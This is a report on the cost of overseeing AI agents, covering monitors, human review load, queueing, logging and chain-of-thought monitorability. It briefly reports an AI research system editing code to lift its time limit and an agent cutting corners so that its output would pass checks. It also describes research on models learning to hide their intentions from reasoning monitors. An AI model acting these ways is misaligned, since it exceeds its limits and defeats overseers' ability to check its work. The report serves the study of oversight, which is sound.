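# What it costs to oversee AI systems, and how far layered safeguards make up for imperfect checks

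## What overseeing an AI system involves, and why more checking is not always safer

Oversight of an AI system is everything people and machines do to notice its harmful behaviour and stop or correct it. Examples include a programmer reading a command before the system runs it and an engineer reviewing the previous night's logs. A monitor is an automated check that reads what an AI system says or does and flags whatever looks harmful. Escalation means passing a flagged action to a more careful and more expensive check, often review by a person.

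Much of the current difficulty comes from agents, AI systems that take actions themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, counts an AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents. An agent's mistake, such as deleting the wrong file, can take effect before anyone checks it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

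Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, trace the problem to what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. The user supplies a goal, a language model turns it into a plan, and a layer of software carries the plan out. At each step the agent can misread the user, lose context or cut corners. Their example is the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. Its testers had limited how long an experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

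Testing before release catches some of this. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list in advance all the action sequences of a system meant to work without step-by-step instructions. Some checking therefore has to happen while the agent works, or afterwards.

### Steering, monitoring and auditing in practice

Passi and Singh describe three oversight practices: steering the agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs, and auditing it after it finishes. They observed scientists in a computational biology laboratory who were testing how well coding agents handle ordinary analyses of fruit fly behaviour.

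Steering means setting an agent's limits (which folders it may open, how much computing time it may use) and giving it guidance about the task. The laboratory team argued over how much guidance to give. A minimal prompt stated the goal, the data and the desired output, and left the agent to find a method, which exposed its wrong assumptions. A maximal prompt supplied intermediate steps and helper functions, but risked giving away the solution. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, while the maximal prompt used more tokens, the units of text that determine what a run costs. Instructions therefore also add to computing costs and take up the time of the scientist who writes them.

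Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. One of the scientists' tasks was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. The lead researcher checked the work by plotting the left and right leg tips. A walking fly's legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they do not, an earlier step has failed. The plot takes seconds to read, but it can look fine even when every label is off by one video frame. An agent can cause this error by carelessly moving data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so this is a better example of a good warning sign than of live supervision.

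Passi and Singh also classify human approval as a form of real-time monitoring. A person must say yes before an action goes ahead, so unlike watching, approval stops the work until the person answers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. The paper also warns against treating a "human in the loop" as a single safeguard, because approving a plan, watching a stream of activity and investigating an incident each involve different information, delays and workloads.

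Post-hoc auditing reconstructs what the agent did. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed tolerance, and the agent would have passed if the team had checked only the output.

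Reading the steps caught the error, but it is slow. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked the system which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and an auditor would have had to read a 7,230-word log.

Working developers seem to ration their effort accordingly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025. These developers set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent and reviewed its finished code, but they rarely watched it in real time. One read and approved every line in serious engineering work, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The researchers suspect that live monitoring was rare because developers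 split their work into small tasks that an agent finishes quickly and that they can then test. They call this attitude "efficient, not perfect" oversight. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the researchers' employer. Passi also worked on all three studies of human overseers mentioned so far, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

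### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

As an example, a made-up company runs 50 coding agents, each taking 20 actions an hour, or 1,000 actions an hour in total. Each action costs $0.02 to run. A human review takes two minutes, and reviewers earn $60 an hour. One action in 10,000 is harmful, and a harmful action causes an average loss of $10,000. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not evidence of how real agents behave.

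The base rate is the share of actions that are harmful before any check, here one in 10,000. At that rate, the company's agents take one harmful action every ten hours on average. Each check on an action has one of four outcomes.

| | The check flags or blocks it | The check lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Catch | Miss |
| **Harmless action** | False alarm | Correct pass |

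A check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks. Because the two rates have different denominators, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than there are harmful actions when harm is rare. At the made-up company, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 100 false alarms over ten hours, during which there is only one harmful action.

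A miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, penalises an automated check on coding agents 50 points for allowing an action it should have blocked outright, 5 points for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 point for stopping a safe one. Turan chose these weights, and a different check would score best under other weights.

The table also assumes that someone can tell which row an action belongs in. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Role-play by a model is a weak substitute for human judgement, and Turan had filled the set with hard cases, so people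 might agree more often about everyday actions. Even so, a miss rate always depends on someone's decision about what counts as harmful.

### Why checks compete with one another

A check costs money and time on every action it covers, and nearly all of that spending goes on actions that were harmless anyway. For human review the constraint fits on one line:

reviewer minutes = number of actions × share reviewed × minutes per review

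If the total minutes available for review are fixed, a company that doubles its number of agents must halve either the share of actions it reviews or the time it spends on each review. Minutes are only a rough measure of attention, and a better display can help a reviewer do more in the same time. But with the same tools and budget, a company cannot increase the volume of work, the coverage of its checks and the quality of attention all at once.

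*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can take enough resources to defeat the purpose of using an autonomous agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as impossible for humans to approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, according to how risky and reversible the action is. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that reviews get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure, so it counts excessive oversight as a loss of quality as well as speed.

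People who are interrupted too often also find ways to avoid the interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts. That rate could reflect approval fatigue, which is approving by habit after many routine requests, but it could also reflect careful reading, since a perfect reviewer at the made-up company would approve 99.99% of actions. Two other figures are better evidence of avoidance. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some time bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in how they looked.

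Users who turn off approval prompts can still oversee an agent. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or because the agent was slow or excessive, which has little to do with preventing harm.

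Organisations feel the same pressure as individual users. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that a bottleneck in oversight gives them a reason to narrow what they oversee. It proposes pausing only the action that awaits a decision and any later steps that depend on its result, while the agent continues with everything else.

Many developers hope to escape the constraint with layered safeguards, which combine several imperfect checks so that one may stop what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage. However, the layers may miss the same cases for the same reasons, and the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising a later edition of the report, notes that evidence of how well safeguards work in real conditions remains limited.

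### What over-monitoring means

Over-monitoring means adding checks that cost more than the harm they prevent or that make the other checks worse.

The cost condition is a matter of arithmetic. A check pays for itself when

chance of harm × share of harm caught × loss > cost of the check

At the made-up company, an average action carries an expected loss of $10,000 ÷ 10,000, or $1, and a two-minute review costs $2. If the company reviewed every action, even a reviewer who never missed anything would cost twice what the reviews saved. Such a reviewer would break even on actions with a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing the average loss of $10,000. But risk varies widely between actions. Deleting a customer database may warrant far more than two minutes of review, and listing the files in a folder warrants none.

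The other condition concerns attention. Turan compares two monitors for the same coding agent, one that escalates five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that escalates five hundred. The second can be less safe, though it looks safer, because by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer is tired and clicking "approve", and a malicious action far down the queue goes through, whereas a reviewer with five requests reads all five.

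Turan put numbers on the comparison in a simulation. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches a floor of 20%, so that after ℓ reviews it stands at

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

When the reviewer's capacity, C, was 25, the smallest share of dangerous actions got through when the monitor escalated 64% of all actions. At that rate, 42% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the monitor escalated everything. With a capacity of 50, fewer got through at every escalation rate, but escalating 72% of actions still worked better than escalating all of them.

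Turan acknowledges that this proves little. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody fitted the curve to real people. The shares that got through are also high partly because the monitor was weak and the test actions were hard. The simulation does show that if reviewers tire at anything like this rate, sending them more actions can let more harm through. Hiring more reviewers would reduce tiredness because each would face fewer requests, but every extra review at the made-up company would still cost $2.

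## Counting what each check costs

The $2 price of a review at the made-up company covers only the reviewer's time. A check can also use computing power, hold up the agent and stop work that was harmless. Averaged over all actions, the costs add up like this:

cost per action = machine cost  
+ share reviewed × minutes per review × wage per minute  
+ share wrongly blocked × cost of a wrong block  
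+ average delay × value of time

### The four terms

Machine cost is the computing bill for the agent's own action and for any monitor that reads it. Only the monitor's part is strictly a cost of oversight, but the agent's part is useful for comparison. The made-up company has no monitor yet, so its machine cost is only the agent's part, $0.02.

The second term is human review. If people review 10% of actions for two minutes each, at a wage of $60 an hour ($1 a minute), review costs an average of 0.10 × 2 × $1 = $0.20 per action. That is ten times the $0.02 it costs to run the action, so a company whose agents take 1,000 actions an hour pays $20 for computing and $200 for review. The two costs are equal when people review 1% of actions.

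Both the minutes and the wage are easy to underestimate. The wage should include everything the employer pays for an hour of someone's time, such as payroll taxes. The minutes should include the time it takes to notice the request, put other work aside, find out what the agent was doing and decide whether the request is urgent. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, quotes an engineer at Anthropic whose agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same tone. The engineer compares this to hearing the same alarm over a juice box that needs opening and a finger that is bleeding.

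The third term covers harmless actions that a check stops. If a monitor flags a harmless action and a reviewer then lets it through, the cost is already in the review and delay terms, and counting it here would count it twice. A wrong block costs more when nobody overturns it, because the agent may spend tokens looking for another route, or give up and leave the job to an engineer. Suppose the made-up company wrongly blocks 0.5% of actions and each block takes ten minutes of an engineer's time at the same $60 an hour. That adds 0.005 × $10 = $0.05 per action. (These figures, like the others for this company, are invented.)

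Delay is the hardest term to estimate. A two-minute review takes two minutes of the reviewer's time and at least two minutes of the agent's, so it counts in two terms. But an idle agent uses hardly any computing power, and its waiting costs something only if somebody needs the result sooner or the agent would otherwise have done other useful work. The Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Anthropic's agent sessions come from waiting for people. Hochstein points out that the company's study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If keeping them busy doesn't matter, much of that waiting costs almost nothing.

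In the example, suppose a reviewed action waits six minutes in total and an agent's time is worth $6 an hour, or $0.10 a minute. If 10% of actions are reviewed, the average delay is 0.6 minutes per action, which costs $0.06. The four terms add up to $0.33, including $0.02 for the agent's own computing.

### Fixed costs and logging

Some costs hardly depend on how much the agents do. Someone has to build the logging system, write the monitor, connect it to the agents and adjust it when it flags the wrong things. To include these costs, divide the monthly total by the number of actions in the month:

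fixed cost per action = monthly fixed costs ÷ actions per month

If the made-up company's agents work 160 hours a month, they take 160,000 actions. Fixed costs of $16,000 a month would add $0.10 per action, for a total of $0.43. With twice as many agents, the same $16,000 would add $0.05 per action.

| Cost | Per action at the made-up company | Monthly bill if the number of agents doubles | If computing gets cheaper |
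|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | $0.02 | Doubles | Falls |
| Human review | $0.20 | Doubles | Stays the same |
| Wrong blocks | $0.05 | Doubles | Falls slightly, because retries cost less |
| Delay | $0.06 | At least doubles, and rises further if queues grow | Stays about the same |
| Logging, storage, building and tuning | $0.10 | Stays about the same until the company needs more storage | Storage gets cheaper, engineers do not |

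A real service shows the same effect of volume. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for companies, describes a conversational agent that signs up new bank customers. The agent costs $10,000–$15,000 at 2,500 new customers a year and $15,000–$20,000 at 5,000, so the cost per customer falls from $4–$6 to $3–$4. McKinsey counts cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent as fixed costs, but these costs recur. It notes that agents in live use often need adjusting every couple of days as models, company systems and business requirements change. Each adjustment may also mean adjusting the monitor that watches the agent.

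Part of the cost of logging is fixed, because the company builds the system once, but the rest grows as each action adds to the records. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that if the bank logs every language model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents, keeping and processing the records becomes impractical. Money alone would not solve the problem, because different companies hold different parts of the record and do not share them.

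Srikumar and Nguyen give no dollar figures for logging, but storing the text that agents write is unlikely to be the main expense, since a million words of English take up about six megabytes. Agents read much more than they write, because at every step the software typically sends the model the conversation so far and any files the agent has opened. A log that keeps each call in full therefore stores the same text many times. The bank also needs staff time to search the records, protect the personal data in them and decide how long to keep them.

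Srikumar and Nguyen suggest recording less, a remedy they borrow from computer security. Network engineers, for instance, may log one packet of data in every thousand. Sampling this way works well for measuring traffic, but less well for reconstructing what an agent did, because the company will usually have no record of a rare harmful action.

They also list two costs that come after logging. Automated checks can add more than 20% to the computing bill, and people have to be paid to look at what the checks flag. At the bank, whoever reviews a flagged application must decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. That takes knowledge of lending rules, so the bank cannot hire the cheapest reviewer, and the wage in the formula goes up.

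### What cheaper computing changes

By 2024, the price of running a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2022, had fallen from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?* Companies' spending on language models still tripled in the 12 months to the end of 2025, and a fifth of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations had limited their use of AI because of its running costs.

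Part of the explanation is that agents do more work per request. *Unlocking agentic value*, from the accounting and consulting firm EY, describes a customer service chat that once cost $0.04 and may cost $1.20 now that the assistant looks things up with tools, makes plans and hands tasks to other agents. EY adds that some costs, such as evaluating the agent and updating its knowledge base, may never appear on the model vendor's invoice. A company that reads only the invoice will therefore underestimate what its agents cost and may miss most of what it spends on oversight.

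Cheaper computing doesn't make people read faster. If the made-up company's running cost fell from $0.02 to $0.002 per action, having people review just one action in a thousand would cost as much as running all thousand. The total bill would be lower, but review would make up a larger share of it.

Human review costs far more than automated review. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, a person needs 50 hours to read a million tokens, which costs $3,000 at $60 an hour. McKinsey gives the July 2026 price of reading a million tokens as about $5 for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and $0.20 for an earlier lightweight model. On these figures, a person costs 600 times as much as GPT-5.5 to read the same text, and 15,000 times as much as the lightweight model. The comparison leaves out quality, and a cheap model may miss what a careful person would see. It also overstates the human cost because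 reviewers skim, but no plausible amount of skimming closes a gap of that size. Companies therefore look to automated monitors to cover most actions.

### Two reported workloads

McKinsey gives the clearest published estimate of oversight's share of an AI agent's cost. For an agent doing customer service work in a bank, it puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running cost and tokens at 20 to 25%. Staff from risk management and the relevant business area usually do the checking. McKinsey expects them to review 10 to 20% of runs when the task is signing up new customers.

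McKinsey says the numbers come from its own analysis and experience with clients, but it describes no sample and no method for the split. The numbers are best read as an informed estimate for one kind of work. McKinsey also says that tokens cost much more in tasks such as writing code, and that tightly defined work with few compliance requirements may need less human oversight.

The estimate is at least consistent with the formula. Oversight at 70 to 75% costs roughly three to four times as much as tokens. The made-up company, where a review costs 100 times as much as an action, would reach that ratio by reviewing 3 to 4% of its actions. McKinsey's bank reviews a larger share, but of whole runs, each of which may contain many actions. If both McKinsey figures describe the same kind of agent, one review costs 14 to 38 times as much as the tokens for one run.

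Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 employees were directing six hours of agent work for every hour they worked themselves. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Reading time varies widely between departments. Hochstein lists the study's estimates of the time needed to read a week of output: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The researchers calculated these figures from the average number of tokens per session, using the same rates as above, 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute. They did not time anyone reading. The estimates assume that staff read everything, which nobody does,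 and they don't measure how much staff really read or how much they would need to read to catch a harmful action.

"Meta-work", the study's term for setting up, directing and supervising agents, is a better indication of what people do. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, it rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein notes that the share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%.

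The 22% includes more than checking, because meta-work covers writing instructions for groups of agents and building tools to see what they are doing, as well as reviewing results. It is also a share of sessions, which vary in how much of an employee's time they take, so it doesn't directly measure cost. Some meta-work exists to reduce human review. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests for attention, and having one agent review another's output. In the formula, these shift spending from the review term to machine and fixed costs. A company that counted only the hours its staff spent approving actions would record the saving but leave out the work that produced it.

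Anthropic also makes the agents it was studying, and its staff use them far more heavily than most companies do. But supervision rose from 10% to 22% of all sessions, which suggests that it can grow faster than the use of agents. Two points in time are too few to tell whether that share will level off as the tools improve.

### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text as well as the action itself, and may catch a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. But developers may have to give something up to keep the text useful for monitoring, a sacrifice OpenAI researchers have called a "monitorability tax."

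Checking a model by reading its written reasoning limits how a developer can train it. Besides rewarding good results, the developer could penalise the model whenever its reasoning looks bad, which might improve its behaviour at first. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described the danger that the model learns to keep its intentions out of the text and misbehaves anyway. To keep the reasoning informative, the developer doesn't penalise it and gives up whatever improvement the penalty would have brought.

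The tax can also take the form of extra computing. In later work, OpenAI researchers compared models of equal ability. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and they found that the smaller model's longer reasoning was easier to monitor, but that the whole process used more computing. The size of this tax depends on which two models a developer compares, so there is no single rate to put into the formula.

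Third, a developer might decide not to build a model that reasons in its internal numerical states, even though this might be more efficient than reasoning in words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists such a move away from written text as a threat to the first of five conditions for this kind of monitoring: that the written reasoning exists and that the model needs it for complex tasks. If competitors adopted a more efficient design, a developer that kept to text would give up speed or ability, and nobody could measure the loss without building both designs.

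To know what the tax achieves, developers need to measure how readable the reasoning is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. Because an advanced AI monitor might understand text that people cannot, the scores are meant as a lower limit and an early warning. They would not detect a model that writes down a safe plan and then does something harmful.

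*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that monitoring can work even if the text includes irrelevant reasoning or leaves out some of the thinking behind harmless tasks, as long as the model cannot carry out a dangerous task without leaving readable signs of it. The paper suggests that if the model reasons silently or in encoded text, a separate system might translate the reasoning into readable text. The translator would have its own costs, since somebody would have to build it, run it and check that it translates correctly.

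As of 2026, companies that deploy agents do not always receive the reasoning text that developers keep readable. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that vendors offer on running models, reports that Anthropic can return the raw reasoning to customers. OpenAI provides only summaries, as a deliberate safety choice. Google shows the full reasoning in its web console but sends customers' software only a cryptographic signature. A company that wants its own monitor to read an agent's reasoning has to consider this when choosing a vendor. There is also no agreed way to report how readable the reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures* sets out what developers should disclose and leaves the method of measurement to them, which allows methods to improve but makes developers' figures harder to compare.

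For the made-up company, even a large increase in computing costs would be small compared with the cost of human review. If readable reasoning raised the running cost by half, it would add $0.01 per action, as much as reviewing one more action in every 200. If it made the agents less capable, the cost could be much higher, because that would affect all their work.

### What oversight saves

These figures leave out what oversight saves. An average action at the made-up company carries an expected loss of $1, so oversight saves $1 per action times the share of harm it catches. If reviewers check a random 10% of actions and never miss anything, they catch 10% of the harm and save $0.10 per action. The review alone costs $0.20, so the company loses money. If a monitor picks the 10% instead, and its picks include 80% of the harmful actions, the same reviewers save $0.80. Oversight costs $0.41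 once wrong blocks, delay and fixed costs are included, and even if the monitor added a few cents, the savings would be well above the cost. The cost of checking barely changes between the two cases, so a cost figure alone cannot show whether a company is spending too much.

Oversight can also make it possible to use an agent at all. In McKinsey's illustrative example of opening a bank account, five to seven agents do the work and two to four teams of people oversee them, yet the total cost per customer can fall from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30. If the bank's risk managers or its regulator would refuse to allow the agents without those teams, the saving depends on the oversight, and the cost of the supervised agents should be compared with the cost of the old way of opening accounts, not with the cost of unsupervised agents. But if the bank would have been allowed to use the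 agents with half as many reviewers, the cost of the other half has to be justified by the losses they prevent.

Srikumar and Nguyen make a related argument that companies in computer security learned that monitoring built after a breach always costs more than monitoring built in advance. They offer no figures, and "always" is too strong. A company that never has a breach saves money by building nothing, and one that builds too early may pay for tools that do not suit the agents it later uses. The argument is more convincing for logging, because a company cannot go back and record what it missed.

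Better data could settle much of the disagreement. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, calls for evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems, where it changes the agent's planned action and where it only adds delay. Pan allows that companies may still need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers seldom intervene. For each checkpoint, a company would also have to record the minutes spent, the harmless actions stopped and an estimate of what the harmful actions it stopped would have cost.

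Some proposals would make parts of this information public. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that organisations automating AI research track how researchers divide their time, which would help measure the cost of oversight, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them, which would help measure what gets past it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes measures of how well the company oversees its agents' actions and how it divides its computing power.

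The estimate of prevented losses will probably remain the least reliable number, because nobody sees what a stopped action would have done. A company could switch off a check at random for some low-stakes actions and compare the losses. But the made-up company has only about 16 harmful actions a month. Splitting its actions evenly could easily put six harmful ones in one group and ten in the other by chance, so the company would need many months to detect anything but a large effect. And if an average loss of $10,000 consists of many small losses and a very rare one of millions, a year without a serious loss would be weak evidence that the company doesn't need the check.

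## Finding the point where human review becomes the bottleneck

Estimating the losses that oversight prevents is hard, but working out whether reviewers can keep up is not. A company needs three numbers: how many requests for review arrive each hour, how long a review takes and how many reviewers it has. Together they give the load, the share of the reviewers' time that the requests fill:

load = requests per hour × minutes per review ÷ (number of reviewers × 60)

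If each review takes two minutes, one person can handle at most 30 requests an hour, or 3% of the made-up company's 1,000 actions an hour. Reviewing 10% of actions would take 200 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy 3.3 people full-time. Reviewing every action by the company's 50 agents would take 33 people.

Thirty reviews an hour is the maximum for someone who never pauses, and nobody works that way. Reviewer capacity, the number of reviews a person can do in a given time without the quality falling, is therefore lower. If reviewers can concentrate for 45 minutes of every hour, meeting the 10% target takes 4.4 people.

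Repeat reviews add to the load. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that whenever an agent fixed a problem, they had to review its code again, because it might have changed other parts. Suppose a reviewer sends back a fifth of all requests, and each one returns for another full review that may fail at the same rate. The number of reviews then rises by a quarter, so a reviewer who spends 80% of their time on first reviews has no time left.

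Above 100% load, the result depends on whether the agents wait for an answer. Suppose the made-up company has one reviewer and still wants 10% of actions reviewed. If the agents carry on and the reviewer checks their actions afterwards, the backlog grows by 70 requests an hour. After an eight-hour day it holds 560 requests, nearly 19 hours of work. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the backlog can never exceed 50 requests, but at 30 reviews an hour and one review for every ten actions, the agents can take only 300 actions an hour between them. Fifteen agents could do that much, so on average 35 are idle.

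### Why waits grow before reviewers are fully busy

A reviewer with a load below 100% can keep up on average, but requests do not arrive evenly. Several may come at once, and the minutes when none came are already lost. The standard formula for a queue with one server, here one reviewer, gives the average time a request waits before its review begins:

average wait = review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

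The last part of the formula, load ÷ (1 − load), is the average number of requests ahead of a new one, including any that the reviewer is working on. At 80% load, four requests are ahead, so at two minutes each the new one waits eight minutes. At 95% load, 19 are ahead, and the wait is 38 minutes.

| Load on one reviewer | Requests per hour | Share of the made-up company's actions | Average wait |
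|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 1.5% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 24 | 2.4% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 27 | 2.7% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 28.5 | 2.85% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 29.7 | 2.97% | 3.3 hours |

Raising the load from 80% to 95% adds only four or five requests an hour but makes the wait almost five times as long. A request then takes 40 minutes, including the review. At the $0.10 a minute assumed earlier for an agent's time, the delay costs $4, twice as much as the review.

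A busy reviewer also takes longer to recover from an interruption. If a reviewer at 80% load is away for an hour, 24 requests pile up. The reviewer can then handle only six more requests an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes four hours. At 95% load it takes 19 hours, more than two working days.

The formula depends on several assumptions. Requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. Review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). One reviewer takes the requests in order of arrival, nobody withdraws a request, and the pattern lasts long enough for the averages to settle.

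Real waits can be shorter or longer than the formula predicts, because real queues don't match its assumptions. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average wait would be half as long. If many agents started work at nine in the morning and sent their requests together, the wait would be longer. Agents that stop and wait send no new requests, so with only 50 agents the formula overstates very long waits. The formula also ignores the possibility that a reviewer will hurry when the queue is long, which shortens the wait but may let more harm through.

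Adding a second reviewer who draws on the same queue cuts the average wait at 28.5 requests an hour from 38 minutes to about 35 seconds. Sharing a queue also helps larger teams. Four reviewers handling 100 requests an hour have a load of 83%. If each has a separate queue, the average wait is ten minutes, because one reviewer may have a backlog while another has nothing to do. With one shared queue, the average wait is about two minutes. However, reviewers who share a queue see more requests from agents and projects they do not know, so each review may take longer.

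### The speed limit that review sets

Even with no queue at all, a human check limits how much faster a job can get. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the original time spent on the part that cannot go faster, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose a job needs 90 minutes of an agent's work and 10 minutes of human checking. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the job takes 9 + 10 = 19 minutes, a speed-up of 5.3. If the agent becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes just under 11 minutes, a speed-up of 9.2. The checking still takes 10 minutes however fast the agent gets, so the job can never run more than ten times faster.

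The law covers the time one job takes. Hiring more reviewers lets a company finish more jobs at once but does not shorten the check on any of them. If faster agents produce more for people to read, and the check in this example grows to 20 minutes, the maximum speed-up falls from ten to five. Time spent waiting for a reviewer has the same effect as a longer check, and faster agents lengthen the queue by sending requests closer together.

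Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for such a limit in data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits, which are small, recorded sets of code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

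The economists explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. How much gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without a matching increase in human effort. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which means code is a poor substitute for human work. Below an elasticity of 1, even unlimited code produces a limited gain at the next stage:

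maximum gain = w^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

In this formula, w is the weight of human effort at that stage and σ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, the model's equation for a single stage is identical to Amdahl's law, and a human weight of one tenth gives a maximum gain of ten. With the estimated elasticity of 0.25, the same weight gives a maximum gain of only 2.2. These limits depend on holding human effort fixed at every later stage, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification, since developers who save time on coding can spend some of it on reviewing.

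The study is good evidence that much of the extra code does not lead to extra releases, but weaker evidence that review is the reason. The researchers inferred the human bottleneck from how the gains shrank and did not measure time spent reviewing. The steepest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines of code to 3.9 times as many files touched, comes before a colleague would normally review anything. Developers checking their agents' code may explain part of that drop, and so may wordier code. The next large drop is from 2.5 times as many pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) to 1.5 times as many projects. Slow reviews could cause that, but so could developers making more changes to the same projects. A team that releases software once a month may also put more into each release without releasing more often.

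### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses direct records of reviews at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The officer measured output in merged pull requests, the ones that become part of the main code. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

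By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much, so the researchers are less sure how much of the increase AI caused. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while its number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, which doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by using automated reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

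People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. The steady number of commented reviews suggests a capacity limit, but since a person could do far more than three a month, the limit was probably the time and attention reviewers could spare from their other work. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so counting comments understates how much people checked.

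Delays peaked in 2025 and then fell. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first recorded change to the end of the process. For those with a comment from a human reviewer, the figure was 114 hours, and in 2026 it was still about 73, compared with 63 before the volume increased. Overall delays fell because more pull requests were merged without careful human review.

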